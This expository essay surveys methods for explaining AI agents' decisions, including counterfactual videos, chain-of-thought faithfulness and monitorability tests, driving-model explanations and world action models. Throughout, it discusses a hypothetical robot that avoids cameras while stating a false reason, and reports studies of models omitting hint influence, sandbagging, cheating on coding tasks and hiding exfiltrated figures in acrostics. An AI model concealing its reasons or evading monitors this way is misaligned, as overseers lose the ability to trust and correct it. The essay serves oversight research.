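When an agent never imagined the rejected option, someone else can simulate it afterwards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, a method that does this for a simulated car on a motorway. At a chosen moment, COViz forces the car to take its second-best action, lets the car's policy continue for seven more steps and shows the result next to what the car actually did.

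The second-best action in COViz comes from the agent's own scores, so it was an alternative in at least that sense. But COViz produces the resulting drive by rewinding the simulator, so the video shows what would have happened rather than what the agent expected.

Amitai and colleagues trained three cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. They then asked people who knew little about AI which of two rewards a car cared about more. One group saw COViz videos, one saw bars from reward decomposition, one saw both, and one saw only ordinary clips of the car. In a second study, each participant used all three types of explanation. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

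| Display | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | Not included |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

Neither study found a significant difference between the videos and the bars, but the two together were clearly better than either alone. This makes sense if people need to know both how the two drives differ and which difference mattered to the agent. A video can show the car staying in the slow lane, and a tall bar for lane position shows that this difference mattered to the agent.

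The size of the benefit is less certain. The combined display had bars for both the chosen and the rejected action, while the bars shown alone seem to have covered only the chosen one, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra bars. Amitai and colleagues describe each single display as better than guessing. But if participants had only two answers to choose from, guessing would have scored 50%, and neither single display reached that. The second study always showed the combined display last, when participants had had more practice, but the first study avoided this problem and found almost the same result.

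Participants did not necessarily prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked the COViz videos first and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant complained that the combination was too confusing. A company that chose explanations by popularity could end up using only the videos, with which participants scored 40%.

COViz also forces only one action before the policy takes over again, which is a weakness for the tray-carrying robot. If the robot takes a single step towards the kitchen and then turns back to the hall, the video shows a slightly longer trip through the hall. Amitai and colleagues noticed this problem with their cars and suggested forcing a whole sequence of actions.

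Other methods show a different situation instead of a different outcome, to find what would have changed the agent's choice. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained an image generator to change a game screen as little as possible while making the agent choose another action. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. He may be avoiding a ghost, or he may have failed to recognise the path. In the altered screen the ghost is gone and Pacman takes the path, which suggests he was avoiding the ghost.

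*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, which adds a "reverse world model" to DreamerV3. The user names the action they wanted the agent to take, and the ordinary world model predicts the result. The reverse model, which learns from the same recordings played backwards, then predicts what the world would have looked like just before that result. The method shows the user this image as the situation in which the agent would have taken the named action.

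Singh and colleagues tested the method on 70 people, using an agent that makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava in a game similar to Minecraft. In each of four scenarios, someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed. Participants had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with a one in 16 chance of guessing both. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, but 37 people also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. The people who saw the images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took about as long to answer. The images helped most when an essential object had moved (86% against 33%). When the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, people with the images found it only 27% of the time, compared with 3% for those without them.

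The difference is large, but the test suited the method unusually well. The researchers trained each agent on a single unchanging layout so that any alteration would confuse it. The generated images could therefore show the kitchen's original layout, and participants could find the problem by comparing it with the current one. An agent trained in hundreds of kitchens would have no single original layout for participants to compare. Participants who saw the images also reported more trust in the agent, which an overseer should not count as a benefit because the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

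The study also measured whether people could find the altered object, not whether the agent would have acted differently in the generated scene. The reverse model doesn't use the policy when it predicts what probably came before a given result. Huber and colleagues did check how often their altered screens changed the agent's action. An engineer could do the same here by giving the policy the generated image as if it came from the camera.

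## How far written reasoning reports the reasons for an action

A robot that writes before it acts can record a rejected option in a few words. Before leaving the pantry, the tray-carrying robot might write, "The kitchen is quicker, but the floor is wet and I'd probably drop the glasses. If it were dry, I'd go that way. I'll take the hall." The overseer can find the answers to all five questions in this note: what the robot expected in the kitchen (dropping the glasses), its aim (keeping them safe), the feature that mattered (the wet floor), the route it rejected (the kitchen) and what would have changed its choice (a dry floor). A rendered frame can show the wet floor, but it can't show the robot's aim or that the robot would have chosen the kitchen if the floor were dry.

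The "if" also lets the overseer test the stated reason. Once the floor is dry, a robot that chose for the reason it wrote will switch to the kitchen. The camera-averse robot could have written the same note, but it would still take the hall. It could write that note without planning to deceive anyone, because a language model learns to write from human text, in which people who carry a full tray around a wet floor give the wet floor as their reason. The model may produce the same sentence whatever led to its choice.

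### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers judge written reasoning by its faithfulness and its monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely a record reflects the process that produced the decision. Monitorability is how well an observer can use a record to detect a given property of the agent's behaviour.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a text that is easy to monitor but not fully faithful. A model doing long multiplication uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down, but a reader who knows this fact can still follow the computation. Even a false text can be monitorable. If the robot writes "the hall is better lit" whenever, and only when, a camera is running in the kitchen, an overseer who has noticed the pattern can tell from this false reason that the robot is avoiding a camera.

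A faithful text is also useless to a monitor who can't read it. Suppose training has led the robot to record its reasons completely and accurately, but in a private shorthand where "k7" means the kitchen camera is on. Guan and colleagues call this a failure of legibility.

Researchers at OpenAI concentrate on monitorability because they consider full faithfulness stricter than a monitor needs and hard or impossible to measure. That is sensible for catching misbehaviour, but someone who wants to know why the robot took the hall needs its text to be faithful at least about that reason. The remark about the lighting is informative only to an overseer who has already discovered by other means what it correlates with.

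### Planting a reason

Researchers cannot read a reason directly out of a network, so they plant one and check whether the explanation includes it. Psychologists did this with people much earlier. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often preferred the pair on the far right. Position had evidently influenced the choice, but no shopper gave it as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing what did. Such explanations can be sincere but false, which psychologists call confabulation. Unlike the shoppers' explanations, which followed their choices, a chain of thought comes before the answer and may influence it.

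In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations report the reasons for their answers. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Researchers now usually plant a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test:

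1. Ask a model questions without hints and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again, each with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Have a second model read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint's influence.

The model answered correctly before the hint was added, so the hint is the most likely cause of the switch. The questions are also open-ended, so the model was unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

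Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge, in their written reasoning, what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier acknowledgment rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In its own test of 12 models with public weights, rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 project at Redwood Research, found that all thirty models it tested were more faithful about wrong hints than about correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Models saw correct hints only on questions they had first got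 wrong, and they may have solved some of these on the second try without using the hint, which would explain part of the gap. When the project dropped every question that a model had ever answered correctly without help, the gap shrank to 19 points.

The remaining gap is a problem for the overseer of the tray-carrying robot. The kitchen camera resembles a correct hint because, like the wet floor, it is a reason to take the hall. A robot that took the hall because of the camera could write a sensible note about the floor and have no conflict to explain.

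The rates also depend on which model judges the reasoning. In the Redwood project, Claude 3 Opus, an older model, rated R1's reasoning as much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts, and the data don't show which judge was right. For many newer models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning. All ten Claude models in the project still followed hints, although the newer ones did so less than the older ones. Anthropic had stated in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, that its recent models no longer followed hints enough for such tests to work.

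A failed hint test, in which the text omits a hint that changed the answer, shows that the text left out a cause. A passed test is less conclusive, because the rest of the text could still be wrong.

### Reasons that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's own message. A robot is more likely to learn about a camera from its sensors, and an office agent might infer its user's politics from an email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such differences affect faithfulness. Its evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts that reveal a preference and 100 controls that don't. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with a cue that shows which political side the user is on. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool result.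 It either summarizes the preference plainly or consists of raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer it.

Gema and colleagues required more than a mention of the preference. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated how often a preference shaped the answer without any such statement:

U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. U is the share of all answers that follow the preference but whose reasoning doesn't record the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

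All 15 models, which had between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Moving the cue from a user message to a tool result lowered V by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). OLMo rarely followed cues from tools, so U is a better measure of the practical risk. U was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results, depending on the model.

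Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, but this did not reliably help. The difference in U between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting cues in the user's message.

A monitoring model also estimated how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Given both the reasoning and the answer, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given only the answer, it scored at most 0.02 lower, so the written reasoning added little information about this kind of influence beyond what was in the answer.

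### Changing the text and watching the answer

A hint test can show that written reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer, but not whether the reasoning itself affected the answer. To test that, researchers alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

For example, the warehouse agent that needs twelve boxes has written that it will take nine from shelf B and then three from shelf A. An experimenter changes "three" to "five" and lets the agent continue. If the agent takes five boxes from shelf A, it is using the number in its text. If it still takes three, it probably worked out the number elsewhere and did not use the text.

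In experiments of this type in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with meaningless filler. They found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, corrupted the reasoning of eleven leading models in four ways: a wrong calculation, a reversed inference, a swapped fact and a deleted step. In about a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request, which rules out that it had simply failed to take in the change.

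Even if the answer doesn't change, the model may have used the text. It may have detected the mistake and silently corrected it, as a careful person would correct a typo in their own notes.

A changed answer is also easy to overrate. Suppose an experimenter replaces "I'll take the hall" with "I'll take the kitchen", and the camera-averse robot goes through the kitchen. The text clearly controls the route, but the camera may have led the robot to write "hall", and the remark about the wet floor may have had no influence. To test the remark, the experimenter would have to change it separately. If "the floor is wet" becomes "the floor is dry" and the robot still writes "hall", the stated reason was probably not the real one.

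### When reasoning has to pass through the text

A model can choose between two routes without writing anything down, because the choice takes little thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that long reasoning does require writing. They base this on the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading language models.

A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can use what the layers computed for earlier ones, but information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in at the bottom.

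In a network with 80 layers, a chain of steps that each need the previous result can span at most about 80 layers unless it passes through the text. Writing 100 tokens allows a chain roughly 100 times as long. If a task needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, some intermediate results have to appear in the text, and the model has to use them.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. The model could give its words meanings that nobody else can decode, although in practice models have learned to use language much as people do. The text may also contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. For example, a robot planning drinks for a three-hour banquet might have to write out a timetable, because it couldn't work out forty trips in a single pass through its layers. But it wouldn't have to write that every route avoids the cameras, because applying that preference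 takes one step per trip, short enough to do inside the network.

Models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute of how difficult a maths problem a model can solve with no written reasoning. The institute measured difficulty as a length of time, with harder problems taking longer. The figure was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make its figure too high.

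Other designs can do serial reasoning without writing text. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra makes limited use of recurrent depth, in which a network runs through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. OpenAI believes this has done little to reduce monitorability so far. Agents that plan with a world model do much more without text. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, for example, runs ten rounds of search, each building on the last, without writing a word. If an engineer gave a robot with such a planner a language model to describe its plans, the serial-reasoning argument would give no reason to expect the planning to appear in the description.

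### Catching behaviour from imperfect text

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that written reasoning can be very informative even when it fails a strict test of faithfulness. Its researchers gave models maths problems that the models had failed in all ten previous attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that now got the problem right must have used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from ones a model could understand at once to ones it had to work out, such as an email thread containing a brainteaser.

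METR used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the text had to either mention the clue or show every major step of the reasoning. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A model that claims to have seen the numbers in a dream, but multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, passes because a reader can follow how it reached 23, while a model that attributes 23 to divine inspiration fails. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed.

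They also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge whether a run had used a clue, given the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, which models often failed to mention.

This is strong evidence that a detector can still identify misleading text, but hard maths makes detection easier. An honest solution takes pages of working, so a correct answer without them looks suspicious. Taking the hall needs no such working. "The floor is wet" is a complete justification, whether or not it is the robot's real reason.

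OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers a wider range of behaviour, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. They are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model.
- Process evaluations use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether a monitor can tell which one the model used.
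- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can verify separately, such as cheating on a programming task, and test whether a monitor can detect it.

The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors did much better with the reasoning than with only the actions and final answer in almost every setting. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but used more computation. Asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped, and its reasoning before each reply was more revealing than the reply itself. However, monitors did very badly on an evaluation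 called Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

These results predate GPT-6 Astra, whose system card reports that its reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Most of the decrease comes from Astra's reasoning being shorter, and sometimes empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol largely disappears when the two models' reasoning is equally long. It persists on others, including a set of health questions to which the researchers add a patient's opinion. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the reasoning gives what looks like an independent medical justification. A robot would be doing the same thing if it avoided a camera but gave a wet floor as its reason.

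### Why the scores are hard to trust

Measuring monitorability remains an unsolved problem, partly because of chance. Suppose the robot takes the hall in 40% of runs when the kitchen camera is off and in 80% when it is on. The camera then accounts for at least half of the hall trips in the second group:

(0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5

Nobody can tell which trips those are, because the robot might have taken the hall on any of them anyway. A monitor can therefore be right about the trips as a group even though nobody can verify its answer about a single trip.

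When the true effect is small, random variation can look like an effect. Guan and colleagues found that this explained one of OpenAI's own results, an apparent drop in monitorability late in a training run. The model had stopped deliberately underperforming on most questions, so the monitor was penalized for failing to detect underperformance that hadn't happened. They correct for this by using some runs to decide whether an effect exists and the others to measure it.

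This leaves fewer questions to measure. When other researchers applied hint tests to three smaller models in 2026, only 3% to 5% of the questions in a set of 500 maths problems showed a clear enough effect. These questions differed from model to model, so each model was in effect given a different test.

A separate problem with tests of misbehaviour is deciding whether the model misbehaved. OpenAI's suite includes programming tasks with length limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet without cheating. The same researchers rebuilt these tasks and found that a model had honestly solved one with a 96-character limit in 93 characters. The test would count this solution as cheating and lower the score of any monitor that judged it honest.

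Clumsier misbehaviour can even produce a better score. In one test, models smuggle confidential figures out of a company while working on another task. Astra was no less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to hide the figures, but it was easier to catch from its actions alone. According to the system card, this was because Astra usually hid them in conspicuous comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

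### Cars that explain their driving

Robots add a further difficulty, because a sentence has to match a movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that write a short explanation and then plan a car's path.

One study compared versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, from before and after reinforcement learning. On 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its explanation hadn't changed or had become worse, so better driving was not good evidence of better explanations.

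Foutter and colleagues then broke the explanation into a description of the scene, a justification for the next move and a named manoeuvre, such as keeping to the lane. They checked five links: camera image to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to planned path, and justification directly to path. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled examples of each link as consistent or inconsistent, and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases. The researchers used these labels to train a critic called Pinocchio, and rewarded a driving model for explanations that Pinocchio rated as consistent.

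On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country not in the training data, all five links held in 27.7% of cases before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only an accurate path raised this to 43.4%. Adding Pinocchio raised it to 61.4% but made the paths about 4% less accurate, and nearly three in ten paths still didn't fit the written justification.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because Gemini both supplied the labels used to train the critic and graded the final results. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning weaker evidence of how the model decides.

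Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it. The camera-averse robot's note is consistent without being faithful, since the floor really is wet, the wet floor justifies taking the hall, and the robot takes the hall. A stronger test would replace "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in the car's reasoning and check that the car turns. The researchers define faithfulness this way, but consider such interventions generally impractical to train on.

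To change what the models saw, researchers had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to each of 66 German scenes. Gemini then judged whether the explanation and the planned path were each appropriate responses to the hazard, and whether the explanation correctly gave the hazard as the reason for the response.

| Model | Explanation responded | Path responded | Both responded, and the explanation gave the right reason |
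|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained only for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is five scenes to three. None of the models was trained on AI-generated images, which may partly explain the low scores.

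In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. A mismatch is harder for an overseer to notice when the planned path is appropriate, because nothing goes wrong. The model trained with Pinocchio planned an appropriate path in 21 of the 66 scenes, but in 16 of those its explanation failed to connect the path to the hazard.

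## Whether robots act on the futures they generate

The tray-carrying robot generates a video of itself crossing the hall, and then it crosses the hall. The video may have caused the movement, or the robot's latent state may have produced both separately, as falling air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings rain. If so, the video would help predict the movement, but changing the video would not change the movement, just as moving the needle would not stop the rain.

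Changing the video while holding everything else fixed will change what the robot does if the video is a cause of the movement, but not if the video is only a second product of the latent state. An overseer who just watches can't tell which is true, because the video matches the movement in both cases. For example, the correctly predicted failures that Sidorov and colleagues found fit either explanation.

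### Causes and second products

World action models (WAMs) that generate the future and the action together rely on a shared latent representation to keep them compatible, according to *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026). Video-then-action designs instead have two stages:

p(future, action | now) = p(future | now) × p(action | now, future)

This makes the video an input to the action, although the network could still learn to ignore most of it.

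*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* explains that in joint generation, the action part of the model reads the video at whatever noise level each denoising step has reached. With ten steps, the video it reads goes from pure noise at the first step to nearly clean at the last. The fully clean video, the one a person would watch, appears only when the actions are also complete, so it can't have caused them, though the noisier versions before it may have.

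A video generated from the same latent state as the robot's actions can still be useful evidence of its reasons. If that state contains a prediction that the robot will slip in the kitchen, the prediction may affect both the video and the route. But nothing in the design ensures that the video matches the route, so new training or an unfamiliar room could change the robot's movements without changing its videos.

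### When the video and the movement disagree

Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Achieve What You Imagined* that a WAM could often generate a plausible video of a completed task before it could produce actions that completed it. They froze the part that generates video and trained only the part that generates actions. A separate world model predicted the results of those actions, and the training rewarded actions whose predicted results resembled both the WAM's own video and a picture of the finished task. On four real tasks, including closing a laptop and nesting cups, the average success rate rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. An overseer who compared only the videos from before and after this training could easily have missed the improvement.

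A case in *EVO-WAM* (2026) shows how much a generated video can differ from the actions that accompany it. The task was to put a blue stapler on a scale. At step 120 of the video, the stapler is on the scale. When the researchers ran the actions in a simulator, the gripper moved towards the scale but never picked up the stapler, which was still on the table after all 194 steps.

A program can catch such mismatches by working out from the video how the robot would have to move, then comparing this with the actions the model generated. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses this check to score candidate actions, but cautions that agreement shows only that the prediction is consistent with itself, and the predicted future may still not come true. Agreement also doesn't show that the video caused the actions, since a video and actions generated from the same latent state can match perfectly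 without one causing the other. Disagreement is more informative for an overseer, because it means the video is a poor guide even to what the robot is about to do.

In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such mismatches in a humanoid robot. The part of the robot that produces actions uses internal features that the video network computes in a single pass over pure noise. It never reads a finished video, so any such video is a separate output by design. The robot could generate a plausible video of its right hand reaching for a banana and still make the wrong movement.

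Qiu and colleagues tested what influenced the movement by replacing the features at one location in the scene at a time and measuring how much the action changed. In one example, the most influential location was on a person in the background. Someone watching the video would see a hand and a banana, with no sign that the bystander had affected the arm. A camera on a kitchen wall could affect the tray-carrying robot in the same way.

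That example may not be typical. Across a set of annotated scenes, replacing features with an average value changed the action 8.4 times as much where the hand met the object as in the background. When features were replaced with zeros, the ratio was only about 2, possibly because zeros are so unlike the network's normal features that they disrupt it wherever they appear.

Qiu and colleagues then trained the video network to make its features more like those of DINOv2, an image-recognition network that separates objects from their surroundings more cleanly. The first ratio rose from 8.4 to 10.3, and success in familiar conditions rose from 34% to 80%. In the scenes they compared, both versions generated plausible videos of the arm moving towards the right object, so the videos gave a viewer little indication of which robot would succeed.

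### Equal success without a generated future

The clearest evidence that a robot doesn't need to generate a future comes from Fast-WAM. Yuan and colleagues compared the standard Fast-WAM model, which generates no future when acting, with three variants on RoboTwin and on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. One variant denoised video and actions together, another generated the video before the actions, and the third had no video training.

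| Version | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| Video training, no future generated | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the others. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns in training, and less by generating a future at run time.

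An overseer therefore can't take a robot's skill as evidence that it uses its videos. But the two versions that generated videos may still have used them. Yuan and colleagues trained each version separately, so these two could have learned to rely on their videos while a version without videos learned to do the same tasks from other information.

The versions also differed much more on some tasks than their averages suggest. In clean scenes, the version that generated no future pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, compared with 52% and 50% for the two that generated one. It opened a microwave in 62% of trials, compared with 3% for the version that denoised video and actions together. With 100 trials per task, these gaps are too large to be chance variation between trials. They show that the versions behaved differently, though the cause could be random differences in training rather than the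 videos.

The other limitation is that the tests resembled the training. RoboTwin's "randomized" setting alters backgrounds and lighting, but 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations also came from heavily randomized scenes. A robot that has trained on many similar scenes may need only the current camera image to act.

Fang, Chen and Cai (2026) dispute the idea that predicting the future matters only as a training aid. They propose that access to future frames during training corrects how the model generates actions, and that a policy limited to the current frame learns only part of this correction. If they are right, the missing part should matter most when the current frame is hard to interpret.

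### Unfamiliar scenes and a future made of noise

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* tested such cases by comparing models with the Fast-WAM architecture that differed only in whether the action part could read the positions that hold the future video. One test was LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks.

| Test | No access to the future | Access to the future |
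|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 96.85% | 97.75% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 53.75% | 67.72% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 88.50% | 96.95% |
| New tasks, learned only from video | 5.90% | 69.90% |

The first row agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result, and the others show what their tests could not. The last row is especially strong evidence that information passes from the predicted future to the action. For those tasks, the researchers trained the video part on recordings without robot commands. The action part had never had a demonstration of the tasks, so it had to get its knowledge of them from the video part. That knowledge was almost useless when the action part couldn't read the future positions.

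In a second experiment, most of the benefit of access to the future came from the first of the model's ten video denoising steps, so the robot can't mainly be copying a finished video. The researchers stopped the video part early, without retraining the model. In the most extreme case, the video part ran once, over pure noise, and the action part used the resulting features throughout. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass raised success by 8 to 90 percentage points over the model without access to the future, depending on the test. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points, and in one test they lowered success by 1.6.

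Noise can help because the network also receives the current camera image and the instruction. Its first guess at the clean video is roughly an average of the possible futures. While computing that guess, the network may also compute where the arm should go, long before it produces a recognisable picture.

When the researchers replaced the noise with zeros and trained the model that way, success in altered scenes fell from 87.5% to 65.3%, and success on new tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. Learned placeholders did about as badly. The researchers attribute this to the video network having trained on noisy video and never on zeros or placeholders. The results fit the idea that the network forms a rough forecast from the noise, but they don't establish what the forecast contains. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar but smaller benefit. Adding features for future positions to a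 version of Fast-WAM, without generating a future, raised its success on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6% to 58.5%.

The robot may therefore not have acted on the details in the finished clip. Nine of the ten steps mainly turned a rough forecast into a sharp video and barely improved the robot's success. If the clip shows a dry patch on the kitchen floor, that patch may have appeared after the network had formed most of what the action part used. An engineer could also store the network's estimate of the clean video after the first pass, but that would still be an approximation, because the action part reads features inside the network rather than the network's output estimate.

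Success rates also can't show whether the later steps affected a choice between two good options. The robot can carry the tray to the dining room through either the hall or the kitchen. If both routes were still possible after the first pass and a later step led to the hall, a benchmark would record a success with or without that step. The overseer's question is about the route, so an engineer would have to compare the robot's movements after one step and after ten, using the same starting noise.

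The researchers then built Simple-WAM, which uses only the single pass and is given pure noise in half of its training examples. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, well above the 67.7% of the model that generates a full video. Its advantage was largest when the change affected the camera images. The researchers suggest that such changes spoil a generated future but can't make pure noise any worse. If so, a bad video can lead to bad actions, which would mean the video's content does have some influence.

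### Corrupting the future and reversing it

Comparing separately trained models can't show whether a given robot uses the future it generates. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study for Samsung, therefore changed the generated future inside trained models while they were acting. Like the earlier studies, it first compared separately trained models, in two pairs. In each pair, only one model's action part could read the generated future. Access to the future raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 points in one pair and 14.9 in the other. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid in familiar conditions, it lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points.

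They then intervened on the two models that had access. These models represent the future in two slots, one for an earlier moment and one for a later one. In one intervention, they mixed noise into both slots at strengths of up to 0.5. In the other, they swapped the slots for part or all of the denoising, so that the later moment came first. They left the current camera frame unchanged in both.

| Strongest intervention | Change in predicted actions | Change in success |
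|---|---|---|
| Noise, both settings | Under 1% | No substantial change |
| Reversed order, familiar conditions | 2.3% to 2.4% | Down 6 to 11 points |
| Reversed order, unfamiliar conditions | 12.8% to 14.4% | Down 24 to 32 points |

The reversal result is good evidence that the generated future is a cause of the action in these models. A second product could be reversed without any effect on the robot. It also fits the earlier comparisons, since the future mattered more in unfamiliar conditions. (The familiar and unfamiliar tests used different benchmarks, so some of the gap between them may come from the tasks.)

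Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on the order of the future and not on its exact content. If they are right, watching the video would be less helpful for learning why a robot moved, because viewers look at what is in the picture, such as a puddle or a camera, and the robot hardly uses it. But a small effect from noise doesn't show that the content is unused, for several reasons.

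The current frame may contain the same information as the predicted future. If the robot can already see the cup, corrupting the cup's position in the predicted future removes only a second copy of that information. As with the bomber Louis's two reasons, removing one may change nothing even if both influence the action. Tang and colleagues deliberately left the current frame intact, which was a sensible way to isolate the future's effect, but it leaves this possibility open.

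Training also makes these networks good at reading noisy futures. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* points out that when a model denoises video and actions together, its action part trains on futures at every noise level. Adding noise to the future gives it a slightly harder version of its normal input.

A simple calculation shows how much can survive. Suppose 400 numbers in a future slot are each +1 if the robot is in the hall and −1 if it is in the kitchen. Mix them in equal parts with random noise that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 400 numbers is now about +0.5 for the hall and −0.5 for the kitchen, with a random error of

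0.5 / √400 = 0.025

The route is still unmistakable. If a small security camera affects only four of the numbers, the random error is 0.5 / √4 = 0.25. The network would then misjudge whether the camera was there about 2% of the time, so even this small detail mostly survives. Tang and colleagues also kept the average and spread of each channel of the latent state unchanged, so any information stored in those survived completely.

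The swap itself is evidence that content matters. It just exchanges the two predicted moments between slots, so it could affect the action part only if that part used what was in the slots. The order of events is also part of what a video depicts, since a clip of the robot entering the hall shows it backing out when played backwards. "Order matters more than content" is therefore better understood to mean that the policy uses the direction and timing of movement and tolerates a loss of fine detail.

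An average change of under 1% could also include a few large changes. In familiar conditions, reversing the future changed actions by only 2.3% to 2.4% but lowered success by up to 11 points, so small average changes can matter a great deal. Success didn't fall substantially in the noise test either, so occasional large changes are less of a concern for tasks with one right outcome. They remain a concern when a robot chooses a route, because that choice may depend on a single early movement.

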